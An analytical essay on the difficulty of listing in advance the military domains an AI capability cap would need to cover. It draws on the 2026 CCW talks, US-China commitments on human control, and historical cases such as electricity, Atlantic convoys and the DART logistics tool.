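# The Problem of Listing Decisive Military AI Domains in Advance

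## Why would a limit on military AI have to name its domains?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, steer drones, plan operations, route supplies, attack and defend computer networks, and sway opinion. Governments have argued about limits for more than a decade, mostly about weapons that pick their own targets. Some politicians now also want to ban AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Neither limit would cover software that far outperforms people at one military task and is useless for anything else. To limit that kind of software, negotiators would have to list the tasks they meant before anyone had seen the software at work.

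### Narrow tools and general systems

A *domain* is a field of activity in which states can compete, such as cyber operations, logistics or persuasion. A *narrow tool* is an AI system that performs well in one domain or a few, and cannot do most other things. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research project commissioned by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes one example, a Russian army program named Groza that calculates range and firing data. Groza cannot plan a campaign or draft a leaflet. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, can do many kinds of work. US forces used it in the operation that captured the former Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and civilians use it to write software and summarise documents.

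A *generality limit* is a rule against AI systems that are capable across many domains. Suppose two states pick twenty unrelated fields, from contract law to chemistry to military planning, test every new system in all of them, and forbid any system that matches human experts in more than three. Calls to ban superintelligence often imply a rule like this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay about superintelligence far more capable than humans "in every field", and that US representative Yassamin Ansari shared it with a call to ban the technology. If legislators used Wang's phrase as the legal definition, the law would ban systems partly for their breadth.

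An artillery program could improve until no human crew came close, then improve another hundredfold, and still pass the twenty-field test, because it is expert in one field and the rule allows three. The same state could build a second program that finds flaws in enemy software and a third that plans supply routes, each better than any human specialist, and these would pass too. Even if the drafters decided that twenty such tools wired together count as one general system, each tool would be lawful on its own, because the rule limits how many fields a system can be expert in but not how well it performs in any one of them.

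Someone who mainly fears that people will lose control of AI can tolerate a gap that exempts an artillery calculator, but for a general staff that fears a rival's army, that calculator may be the main thing the agreement should have covered.

The proposed complement is a *domain cap*, an agreed ceiling on how capable AI systems may be in one named domain. For example, a cap on cyber operations might forbid any system that finds exploitable software flaws above a stated rate, regardless of its other abilities. Domain caps are still only an idea. No state proposes one in the published accounts of the two most prominent diplomatic efforts of 2026, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the dialogue between the United States and China, though a government may have suggested one less publicly.

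### The coverage problem

A cap limits military AI only in the domain it names. The *coverage problem* is the difficulty of naming in advance every domain that a system of caps would need to cover.

It helps to put this in terms of two sets. Let *D* be the set of domains in which a narrow tool could give one state a decisive advantage, which means, roughly, an advantage that lets it impose its terms on a rival. Let *L* be the list that the negotiators write. They want *L* to equal *D*. They know *L* exactly, but they have to guess at *D*, and some of its members may depend on tools that nobody has built. They can go wrong in two ways:

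- **Omission:** a domain belongs to *D* and is missing from *L*. A decisive domain stays uncapped.
- **Over-inclusion:** a domain is on *L* and does not belong to *D*. The cap falls on harmless or civilian work.

Each domain that negotiators add to the list either fixes an omission or covers something that should have been left out, and they may not know which when they add it. A single omission can defeat the whole agreement, because a decisive advantage in one domain is by definition enough to win. Over-inclusion does its damage gradually, through lost civilian benefits, more inspections and fewer governments willing to sign. This favors a long list, though not one so long that no government will sign it.

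Logistics is an awkward domain either to list or to leave out. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR policy note (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), describes armed forces using AI to predict equipment failures, route convoys and allocate spare parts, often by adapting civilian software for transport and inventory. A cap on logistics AI would therefore restrict freight companies too. Without a cap, an army could gain a decisive edge from its supply system without breaking any rule.

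The people best placed to fill the gaps in *L* may also be the least willing to do so. If a state's own laboratories have found a decisive use for AI in an unlisted domain, its negotiators have a strong reason to keep it secret. And proposing a domain for the list reveals to the other side where the state feels weak or where it has been looking.

Negotiators who don't know which military uses of AI will prove decisive can draft a limit in three ways. A *closed list* limits only the uses it names, as in "no party shall deploy AI above level X in cyber operations, target detection or drone coordination." The parties know what they have signed, but any use the list omits remains legal. A *general clause* covers systems by purpose or effect, whether or not anyone has named them, as in "no party shall deploy an AI system that could give it a decisive military advantage." Some arms treaties already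 contain clauses of this form. The parties then have to agree, case by case and probably during a dispute, on whether a given system meets the description. A *permitted list* states what is allowed, and everything else is forbidden or needs approval. This makes unforeseen military tools unlawful from the start, but it also bars unforeseen medical tools until somebody approves them.

A limit on computing power might avoid the need to name domains, and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on such limits.

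### The trouble with "military"

A cap on "military AI" as a whole, with no list of domains, would be hard to apply because the military domain has "no single universal definition", as Persi Paoli and colleagues find. In some countries soldiers help the police, guard borders, fight organised crime and carry medical supplies to rural areas, while other countries limit their armed forces to defence and combat. Persi Paoli and colleagues propose four headings: armed conflict, other operations that require force (such as counter-piracy), support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. They concede that the headings overlap and that a hybrid operation can fall under several. Their survey of military uses for AI ranges from command and intelligence to recruitment, procurement and telemedicine, and they describe it as non-exhaustive.

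Persi Paoli and colleagues do not think the disagreement is an obstacle to governing military AI. That is probably true of the governance they recommend, which consists of shared principles, voluntary norms, measures to build confidence between states, and help for countries with less expertise. Each government can apply a principle of responsible use to whatever its own army does.

A cap on "military" AI would still have to list the activities it covers, because countries can assign the same work to either military or civilian agencies. Suppose one country's army watches its border and a civilian agency does the same job next door. The cap would restrict the army's surveillance software but not the civilian agency's, even if the software were identical. The second country could then move more of its work into civilian agencies without violating the cap.

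### One named item in Geneva

The most advanced talks on military AI concern a single type of weapon, lethal autonomous weapons systems. Human Rights Watch (2026) defines autonomous weapons systems as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its parties argued over these systems at their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

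The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had a similar plan, with twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then circulated a slower version, with fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028. Support looked broad, as 163 countries voted on 29 October in the UN General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution that the International Committee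 of the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

The CCW, however, works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any party can block a decision. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules and that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The parties settled for a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. A group of government experts will do this work and recommend whether the result should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu,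 the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

Even complete success in Geneva would have left most military AI unrestricted. Software that recommends targets to an officer does not engage them, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the definition above. Supply planning, cyber operations and influence campaigns are even further from that definition. This gap follows from the treaty's purpose. Thöni said the coming work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate. That test concerns how a weapon harms people, not how much strategic advantage it gives, and a tool that lets an army move twice as fast as its enemy may harm nobody directly.

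Rules on human control would not cap what the named weapons can do either. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that AI can bring significant tactical advantages to a weapon even when a human makes the final decision to fire.

The uncovered uses of AI already occur in war. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the Pentagon has used Claude in the war against Iran. Grantland and colleagues quote US Department of Defense plans for AI decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

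The UN General Assembly and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) both address uses of military AI beyond weapons. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. So far the two forums have produced only declarations and calls for further study. At the REAIM summit in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the closing declaration, but neither the United States nor China did.

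### The United States and China

Two governments negotiating directly don't have to wait for 126 others. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two official texts side by side, and they differ even on the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue".

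The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports remarks that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made on 10 November. He hoped the US and China would share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would alert each other to serious incidents. He did not mention limits on AI capability.

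Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His account is weak evidence of a commitment. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

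Taken at face value, the understanding applies to every domain without naming any. It does not solve the coverage problem, because it governs who decides and sets no limit on how good the tools may be. A state with a superhuman campaign planner could comply by having a general approve each plan. Bessent himself said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

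The two governments have also yet to settle which operations count as "major", which is a smaller version of the naming problem. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

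## What makes a capability decisive, and does it belong to one domain?

Writers on war and technology use "decisive" for three different outcomes. A *battle-winning* capability lets a force beat its enemy in one engagement or one kind of fighting. A *war-winning* capability lets a state impose its terms on a rival, by fighting or by a threat that the rival believes. A *decisive strategic advantage*, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it in *Superintelligence* (2014), is a lead big enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

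The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows that a military can win battles without winning the war. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that US forces dominated the skies and carried out over 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran still fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and when the article appeared, its government remained in power and had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the campaign as another failure of strategic air power, this time with AI in use. One campaign can't show what far better tools would do, but this one suggests that using software to find more targets doesn't necessarily force a government to accept terms.

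Politicians as well as philosophers discuss world domination. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) quotes Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

Domain caps make the most sense as a guard against war-winning advantages. If drafters tried to prevent battle-winning advantages, *D* (the set of domains that need a cap) would include nearly every military use of AI, since armies buy these tools to win engagements. World domination is too high a threshold, because a treaty that applies only when a state could conquer the world would do little to reassure a government that fears losing a war to its neighbor. A state that cannot defeat its main rival cannot conquer the world either, so caps that prevent war-winning advantages would also block the military routes to Bostrom's outcome. They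 would not stop a state from reaching it by outgrowing all the others economically.

### The wonder weapon

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025), a vice president of the American research organization RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI might produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His testimony draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Such a system might find and exploit flaws in enemy networks so well that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to strike back through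 cyberspace.

Armies run their air defenses, supply orders and communications on software. An attacker that could make all of it fail at once would need no superiority in any other field. The victim would still have its tanks and missiles, but its commanders could not coordinate them. A lead in one domain would therefore give the attacker a lead in several others.

Mitre's strike would not by itself win the war. It prevents the victim from retaliating with a cyberstrike, but a victim with nuclear weapons might still be able to launch them, and that could deter the attacker from making any demands. The strike also has to work almost everywhere on the first attempt, because a partial success warns the victim, and the attacker cannot fully rehearse on the systems it is targeting.

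Mitre attributes his wonder weapon to AGI, which a generality limit would forbid. But a narrow tool that only found software flaws would fall outside that limit and could be just as useful to an attacker. This gap is probably the best argument for listing capped domains, and it makes cyber operations the obvious first entry.

Other RAND researchers give reasons to think that such an advantage would not last. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) compares cyber offense with cyber defense. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, published under the same title, AI could make military networks more resilient in the long term, although attackers will always keep some ability to get in. The reasoning, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, is that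 an attacker today needs one flaw among millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect everything. If AI removes most flaws before anyone installs the software, the defender gains more than the attacker.

The dispute over a cyber wonder weapon is largely about timing. Old software stays in service for years, and a state that was first to get an AI with superhuman ability to find software flaws could attack before its rival had repaired its systems. Capping that ability would also slow the repairs, since the defender needs the same kind of tool as the attacker.

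*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) attributes the race toward AGI to an expectation that the first state to reach it will gain an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage over its rivals. The paper argues that the United States should plan for the transition whatever course it takes. Its "Rideout" strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, is to make the country's AI industry harder to knock out and build ways to counter whatever AI-enabled forces an adversary fields. These measures would not be worth funding if a leader's advantage really were overwhelming, so the strategy presupposes that a country can survive being behind for a while. Frelinger and Mueller were also on the seven-person team that wrote the study of four competitions, so the two RAND publications are not independent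 opinions.

### Electricity as a military technology

Mitre himself told the senators that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers a theory of why this might hold for AI. The theory starts from general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread into most fields and depend on complementary inventions. The paper calls the effect of such a technology on armed forces a *general-purpose military transformation*. This transformation works through many applications, some of them mundane, raises the output of the factories that supply the military, and takes decades to have its largest effects.

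The case study is electricity, from the mid-1800s to somewhat after the First World War. Searchlights guarded harbors at night. Electric instruments calculated ranges for a ship's guns, and a central director could fire them all with one trigger; by 1914 about half the British battle fleet had this system. Navies used radio to coordinate their fleets, and British listeners used it to track German ships. In American manufacturing, electric motors went from under 5 percent of installed horsepower in 1899 to 55 percent in 1919. Britain entered the war with 154 airplanes, and by the end cheap electricity had helped its factories produce 30,000 a year. Few of these changes would have looked decisive at the time.

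The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radar, which relies on reflected radio waves, became important only in the Second World War, about fifty years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888.

Ding and Dafoe then compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military jammed Japanese radio in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare in combat, and its naval mines were advanced enough that Japan sent officers to study them. The Russian armed forces also funded electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it imported high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments until the First World War cut off the supply. At Tannenberg in 1914,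 one of the two main Russian armies had twenty-five telephones and a few Morse machines. German forces read its marching orders and took 100,000 Russian prisoners. Ding and Dafoe say this supports their industrial dependency hypothesis, that a general-purpose technology favors armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it.

Russia was poorer than Britain in most ways, so its backwardness in electricity might simply reflect that. To check, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared in the same decades but had few uses outside war. Russia came much closer to parity here, with 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War and its best classes matching foreign ones. General poverty or a conservative officer corps should have held back submarines as well. The comparison is sensible, but it is weak evidence because it rests on one technology and two countries.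 Ding and Dafoe themselves say a single case has limited generalizability, and Russia's submarines suffered from the same weakness when German engines stopped arriving.

Ding and Dafoe mention in a footnote that a systematic review of 60 military innovations, compiled from 73 books and articles, does not include electricity. Studies of innovation tend to collect objects such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. Electricity was used in war as part of other objects, including gun directors, radios and machine tools, so a catalogue of inventions would not list it under any one heading. Negotiators who drew up *L*, their list of capped domains, from the same literature could easily repeat the omission.

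If AI works like electricity, *D* could be empty, with no single domain that wins a war, and one state could still build up a war-winning lead across many domains. Suppose that a strike's chance of success depends on five things, including detection, communication and the condition of the weapon, and that AI improves each by 15 percent. No inspector would call any one gain decisive, but multiplied together they double the success rate, because 1.15⁵ is about 2.01.

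The submarine is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison with electricity. Ding and Dafoe report that navies adopted it quickly. The first modern submarine entered American service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. AI as a whole may resemble electricity, but a narrow tool built for one military job is more like a submarine, and Ding and Dafoe accept that specialized military AI with few civilian links exists and will keep appearing. Their forecast that AI's main military effects could take until around the 2050s is therefore weak evidence that any particular tool will take that long. They also acknowledge that new technologies may be spreading faster than they used to.

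In a passage that Ding and Dafoe quote, Horowitz argues instead that if commercial companies keep driving AI, military versions will spread quickly and a first mover in narrow AI will struggle to stay ahead. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a dynamo was not enough to electrify an army, and they stress that Horowitz presents rapid spread as only one scenario. A strong industry doesn't guarantee fast military adoption either. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses the case of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants.

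### Skill, and the slowest step

How a new technology changes a war depends on the army that uses it. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that *force employment*, the way an army uses its troops and weapons, explains victory better than numbers or technology do. By skilled employment he means dispersing, using cover, suppressing the enemy with fire while small units move, and keeping reserves in depth. In Normandy in July 1944, for example, a deep German defense stopped British armored divisions that had a large superiority in tanks and aircraft. Technology still matters in his view, because it does severe damage to unskilled armies and much less to skilled ones, which is how he explains the lopsided Gulf War of 1991.

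On this view, the same targeting system could win a war against one opponent and be a modest nuisance to another, so negotiators could not classify it without naming the enemy. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, similarly argues that drone swarms can restore the offense when commanders pair them with a clear operational concept. Daniels, in *The "AI RMA"*, treats technology as one of four elements in a revolution in military affairs, along with new military systems, new ways of operating and changes in organization. He expects that in the near term AI may do more to complete an older revolution, the linking of sensors to precise weapons, than to start a new one. But if skill matters most, software that plans and trains better than any human staff might supply it, and campaign planning would then belong on the list.

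A tool's value depends heavily on everything around it. For example, a force that could find 100 targets a day, approve strikes on 40 of them, and supply munitions and fuel for 30 would make 30 strikes a day. Finding more targets or approving more strikes would not raise that total, because supply limits it.

| Change from the starting force | Targets found | Strikes approved | Strikes supplied | Strikes made |
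|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Target-finding ten times better | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Supply doubled | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Supply and approval doubled | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 |

Tenfold better targeting does not increase the total number of strikes, because supply is the limit, even though this is the improvement most likely to alarm a rival. Doubling supply adds ten strikes, after which approval is the slowest step. If approval is doubled as well, supply becomes the limit again. The decisive domain in this case is the bottleneck, and each improvement can change which domain that is.

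The example leaves out quality. A commander who can choose the best 30 targets from 1,000 will probably do more damage than one who chooses from 100, even though the number of strikes is the same. Still, the example shows why a cap is hard to draft. A cap on target-finding would prevent none of this force's strikes today but might prevent many in five years, once it had fixed its supply problems. Two states that signed the same cap could have different bottlenecks, so one would give up a great deal and the other almost nothing.

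A rule requiring human involvement, like the one Bessent described, applies to the approval step. It would limit the number of strikes only as long as officers spent real time on each decision.

### RAND's four competitions and Lanchester's law

Rather than sorting military AI by domain, Burdette and colleagues divide warfare into four "building block" competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. This approach accounts for the opponent's response, which a list of tools leaves out. For example, AI helps an army find its enemy by combining data from many sensors, but the enemy can use AI to run decoys, produce false radio traffic and time its movements for gaps in satellite coverage. They expect that contest to remain unsettled. They also expect militaries to keep the existing compromise on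 command, in which senior leaders set aims and local units choose the means, because each level knows things the other does not.

Their treatment of quantity and quality uses equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised in the First World War. In the version for aimed fire, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Call the number of expensive fighters *F* and the number of cheap drones *N*, and suppose that each fighter kills at nine times the rate of a drone:

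- drones lost per minute = 9*k* × *F*
- fighters lost per minute = *k* × *N*

The constant *k* sets the pace of the fighting. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays fixed during the battle, 9*F*² − *N*². If it is positive, the fighters win, and if it is negative, the drones win. The size of each force is squared because a larger force both shoots more and gives the enemy more targets to destroy. Doubling a force's size therefore quadruples its strength, as *Drones and the Changing Character of War* explains, while doubling each unit's killing power only doubles that strength.

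In ScienceBlog's account of the RAND study, 300 advanced autonomous fighters face 950 simpler drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left (the square root of the difference). ScienceBlog says the fighters kill nine aircraft for every one they lose, but the nine cannot mean that in the equations, because at that ratio the fighters would destroy all 950 drones and lose only about 106 of their own. It must mean that each fighter kills at nine times the rate of each drone, which produces nine-to-one losses only when the two sides are equal in number.

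ScienceBlog also says that the swarm wins "every time". That is true under the square law, whose equations have no random element, but the margin is small. The two sides break even at 900 drones, and the fighters would win if each were slightly more than ten times as effective as a drone, instead of nine.

The choice of equation matters even more. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the square law to direct fire and a linear law to indirect fire, where extra units also give the enemy more to hit. Under the linear law the comparison is 9 × 300 = 2,700 against 950, so the fighters win with about 194 left. Both laws treat the two forces as isolated, with no reinforcements, so they leave out supply.

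The ninefold figure comes from 1945, when by RAND's estimate the German Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the propeller-driven American P-51D. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team suspects that this is roughly the most that quality can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. That judgment rests on aviation history, and a superhuman combat pilot could overturn it. RAND's argument about cost is stronger. A crewed Chinese J-20 fighter would cost an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If the 300 fighters cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 of them, or a third less than the whole fighter force.

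The winning side in this example has the worse machines. A domain cap would apply to the fighters long before it applied to the drones, so a state could build its decisive force entirely from permitted drones. Preventing that would also require a limit on numbers. Burdette and colleagues do not expect mass to win permanently either. They advise the United States to spend on the assumption that adversaries will adapt, and not to count on gaining an unassailable lead by moving first.

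### A test for the list?

Negotiators might still hope for a rule for choosing which domains to include. Ding and Dafoe offer a candidate in another paper, *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), which asks when a government should treat a technology or resource as strategic. They answer that it should do so when the asset is important, when firms or military organizations left to themselves will not supply or protect it as well as the country needs, and when the benefits are rivalrous, meaning that one country's gain is another's loss. They describe three ways this happens: a lead can be hard for latecomers to match, a technology can upgrade a whole economy, or a country can depend on a supply that others might cut off.

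These criteria would help a ministry decide what to subsidize or protect, but they have two weaknesses as a test for listing. They set no threshold, so negotiators could use them to rank domains but not to decide where the list should end. They also depend on whether the market undersupplies an asset, which has no necessary connection with winning wars. Good routing software would score low as a strategic asset because freight companies already pay well for it and the market supplies it readily, but an army could still win a war with it.

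*The LLM Mirage* (2026) suggests judging AI by its effect on *force-exchange dynamics*, especially whether it makes it cheaper to damage an adversary's most valuable assets. Negotiators could measure some of this. NDTV's *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat*, an opinion article, puts the cost of shooting down an Iranian Shahed drone with a Patriot missile at about $4 million and the cost of the drone at $7,000 to $35,000, so the defender pays at least 114 times as much as the attacker. If AI sharply increased that ratio in a domain, the domain would be a reasonable candidate for the list.

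But the ratio becomes known only after someone has fielded the weapon. *The LLM Mirage* also stresses that cheap unmanned systems often run on relatively simple models, which a ceiling on superhuman capability would not restrict. In addition, the test works only for capabilities that destroy something directly. Better supply software does not, so its effect on each side's losses would be credited to the weapons it supplied.

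## Could superhuman logistics be decisive?

Logistics is the work of moving forces, supplying them and keeping their equipment running. A list of weapons would leave out the software that plans this work, but such software could win a war by letting one army keep fighting after the other ran out of fuel.

### From a better plan to a stronger army

Besides routing convoys and predicting breakdowns, logistics software can forecast what units will need and decide where to keep stocks so that losing one depot does not stop the army. According to Breaking Defense (2024), ARTIV, a program that plans American military airlift, first uses mathematical optimization, without machine learning, to find the best combination of planes, crews, routes and bases. A separate part of the program then uses game theory and intelligence data to estimate what an adversary could do.

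A plan that keeps ports and ships busy gets a force to the front sooner. If planners can accurately predict which parts will fail, they can send spares where mechanics need them, so more aircraft can fly. If an air force with 100 planes raises the number ready on a given day from 60 to 75, it can fly 25 percent more sorties (single flights by single aircraft) without buying more planes.

The effect on endurance can be larger. Suppose a force uses 100 tons of supplies a day, receives 80, and starts with a reserve of 600. The reserve shrinks by 20 tons a day and lasts 30 days. If better routing raises deliveries by an eighth, to 90 tons, the reserve lasts 60 days. If it raises them by a quarter, to 100 tons, supplies no longer limit how long the force can fight.

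Logistics is most likely to be decisive in a campaign that one side can barely supply. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan might be one. The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank, calls logistics a critical vulnerability in any large operation across the Taiwan Strait.

### The size of a convoy

In the Second World War, the physicist Patrick Blackett and other British operations researchers applied statistics to the defense of Atlantic convoys. They realized that a large convoy lost a smaller share of its ships in each attack, since U-boats sank about the same number whatever the convoy's size, and that a large convoy was only slightly easier to spot. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* explains that the data at first seemed to favor small convoys, because sailing in a larger one did not reduce the number of ships sunk per attack.

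They also looked at escorts. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history blog, the expected number of sinkings was the same for large and small convoys if their escorts were equally dense along the perimeter. A convoy's perimeter grows more slowly than the number of ships inside it, so large convoys need fewer escorts per ship.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 ships cross in convoys and that U-boats find every convoy and sink four ships in each. Five convoys of 40 would lose 20 ships (10 percent), while two convoys of 100 would lose 8 (4 percent). If the ships are evenly spaced, a convoy of 100 covers 2.5 times the area of a convoy of 40, but its perimeter is only about 1.6 times as long (the square root of 2.5). If the number of escorts needed is proportional to the perimeter and each small convoy needs six, the five small convoys need 30 in total and the two large ones about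 19.

The finding contradicted naval doctrine. According to a book review published by the Naval Submarine League, Blackett hesitated to recommend the change until he asked himself which size of convoy he would want his children to cross in. New orders followed in spring 1943, after what Weapons and Warfare calls "some weeks of earnest argument", and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing. But large convoys sailed more slowly and crowded the ports.

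The reviewer reports a dramatic fall in losses after the navy took Blackett's advice. Larger convoys can't explain the whole fall, because British aircraft were getting better radar for hunting submarines at about the same time. Still, the navy had lost ships by following a bad planning rule for years of the war, and the researchers used statistics to find the error. A superhuman planner might find many such errors in a modern supply system. But the discovery was easy to copy, because any navy that saw the larger convoys could have worked out the reason for them.

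### Did DART pay for thirty years of AI?

The most famous AI logistics program is the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which the American company BBN helped build for the 1991 Gulf War. It let planners quickly create, evaluate and change transport plans, according to BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997).

Writers on AI often repeat the claim that DART repaid three decades of AI spending by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (August 1994) contains an early version, which says that DART "reportedly" more than offset 30 years of DARPA's spending on AI research. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited that assessment but dropped "reportedly" and widened the claim to all US government investment in AI. Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the claim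 to DARPA itself. Hedberg (2002) attributed it to DARPA's director, Victor Reis, and added that the payback took "a matter of a few months".

The Commerce Department, Tate and Waltz give no calculation of the payback, and none of them identifies what the military avoided buying. The Commerce Department puts Defense Department spending on AI research at about $125 million a year for 1989 to 1994, so a real payback would probably have required savings of at least several hundred million dollars. If Reis was the original source, the claim came from an official describing the value of his own agency's work.

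The dates are another reason for doubt. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, the developers delivered a prototype at the onset of Desert Storm, the January 1991 attack on Iraqi forces. American forces had by then spent about six months preparing. If that date is right, DART may have helped with late arrivals and changes of plan, but it could not have organized most of the build-up, a problem the Commerce Department credits it with solving.

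The troubled deployment of VII Corps, an American force based in Europe, is better evidence that planning matters. Hamilton, in *The VII Corps Deployment to Saudi Arabia*, found that the corps had no contingency plan for the move and at first discounted the importance of transport planning. When the deployment faltered, the US Army's commander in Europe ordered his own staff to take over. This suggests that good planning software can rescue a badly planned move, but it doesn't show that superhuman software would win a war.

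### What Chinese officers write about

Chinese military writers treat logistics as a major use of AI. The RAND study *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers linked to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Their main subject was the *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Logistics was the other prominent use, with articles on managing supplies, transport and maintenance.

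Three researchers at a PLA logistics university argued that logistics speed is a critical bottleneck for large, rapid strikes. Other writers proposed using AI to forecast aircraft fuel needs, predict when container trucks will reach a port, and estimate when equipment will fail. Wang and colleagues think that if these efforts succeed, earlier estimates of how fast the PLA can mobilize supplies could become outdated.

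The review also found more evidence of practical use in logistics than in combat. Army, navy and air force units across China report using AI to manage warehouses. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster kill-chain decisions and cooperation among AI agents, though they cite a January 2026 television report of one operator controlling more than 200 drones. This could mean that warehouses are easier to automate than battles, or just that the PLA is more willing to publicize its work on logistics.

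The findings also depend on which articles are reviewed. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed over 370 articles from the PLA's official newspaper and organized its findings around four themes: situational awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and influence on people's minds. Logistics is not one of them. RAND's evidence supports listing logistics as a candidate for a cap, but not ranking it above the other candidates.

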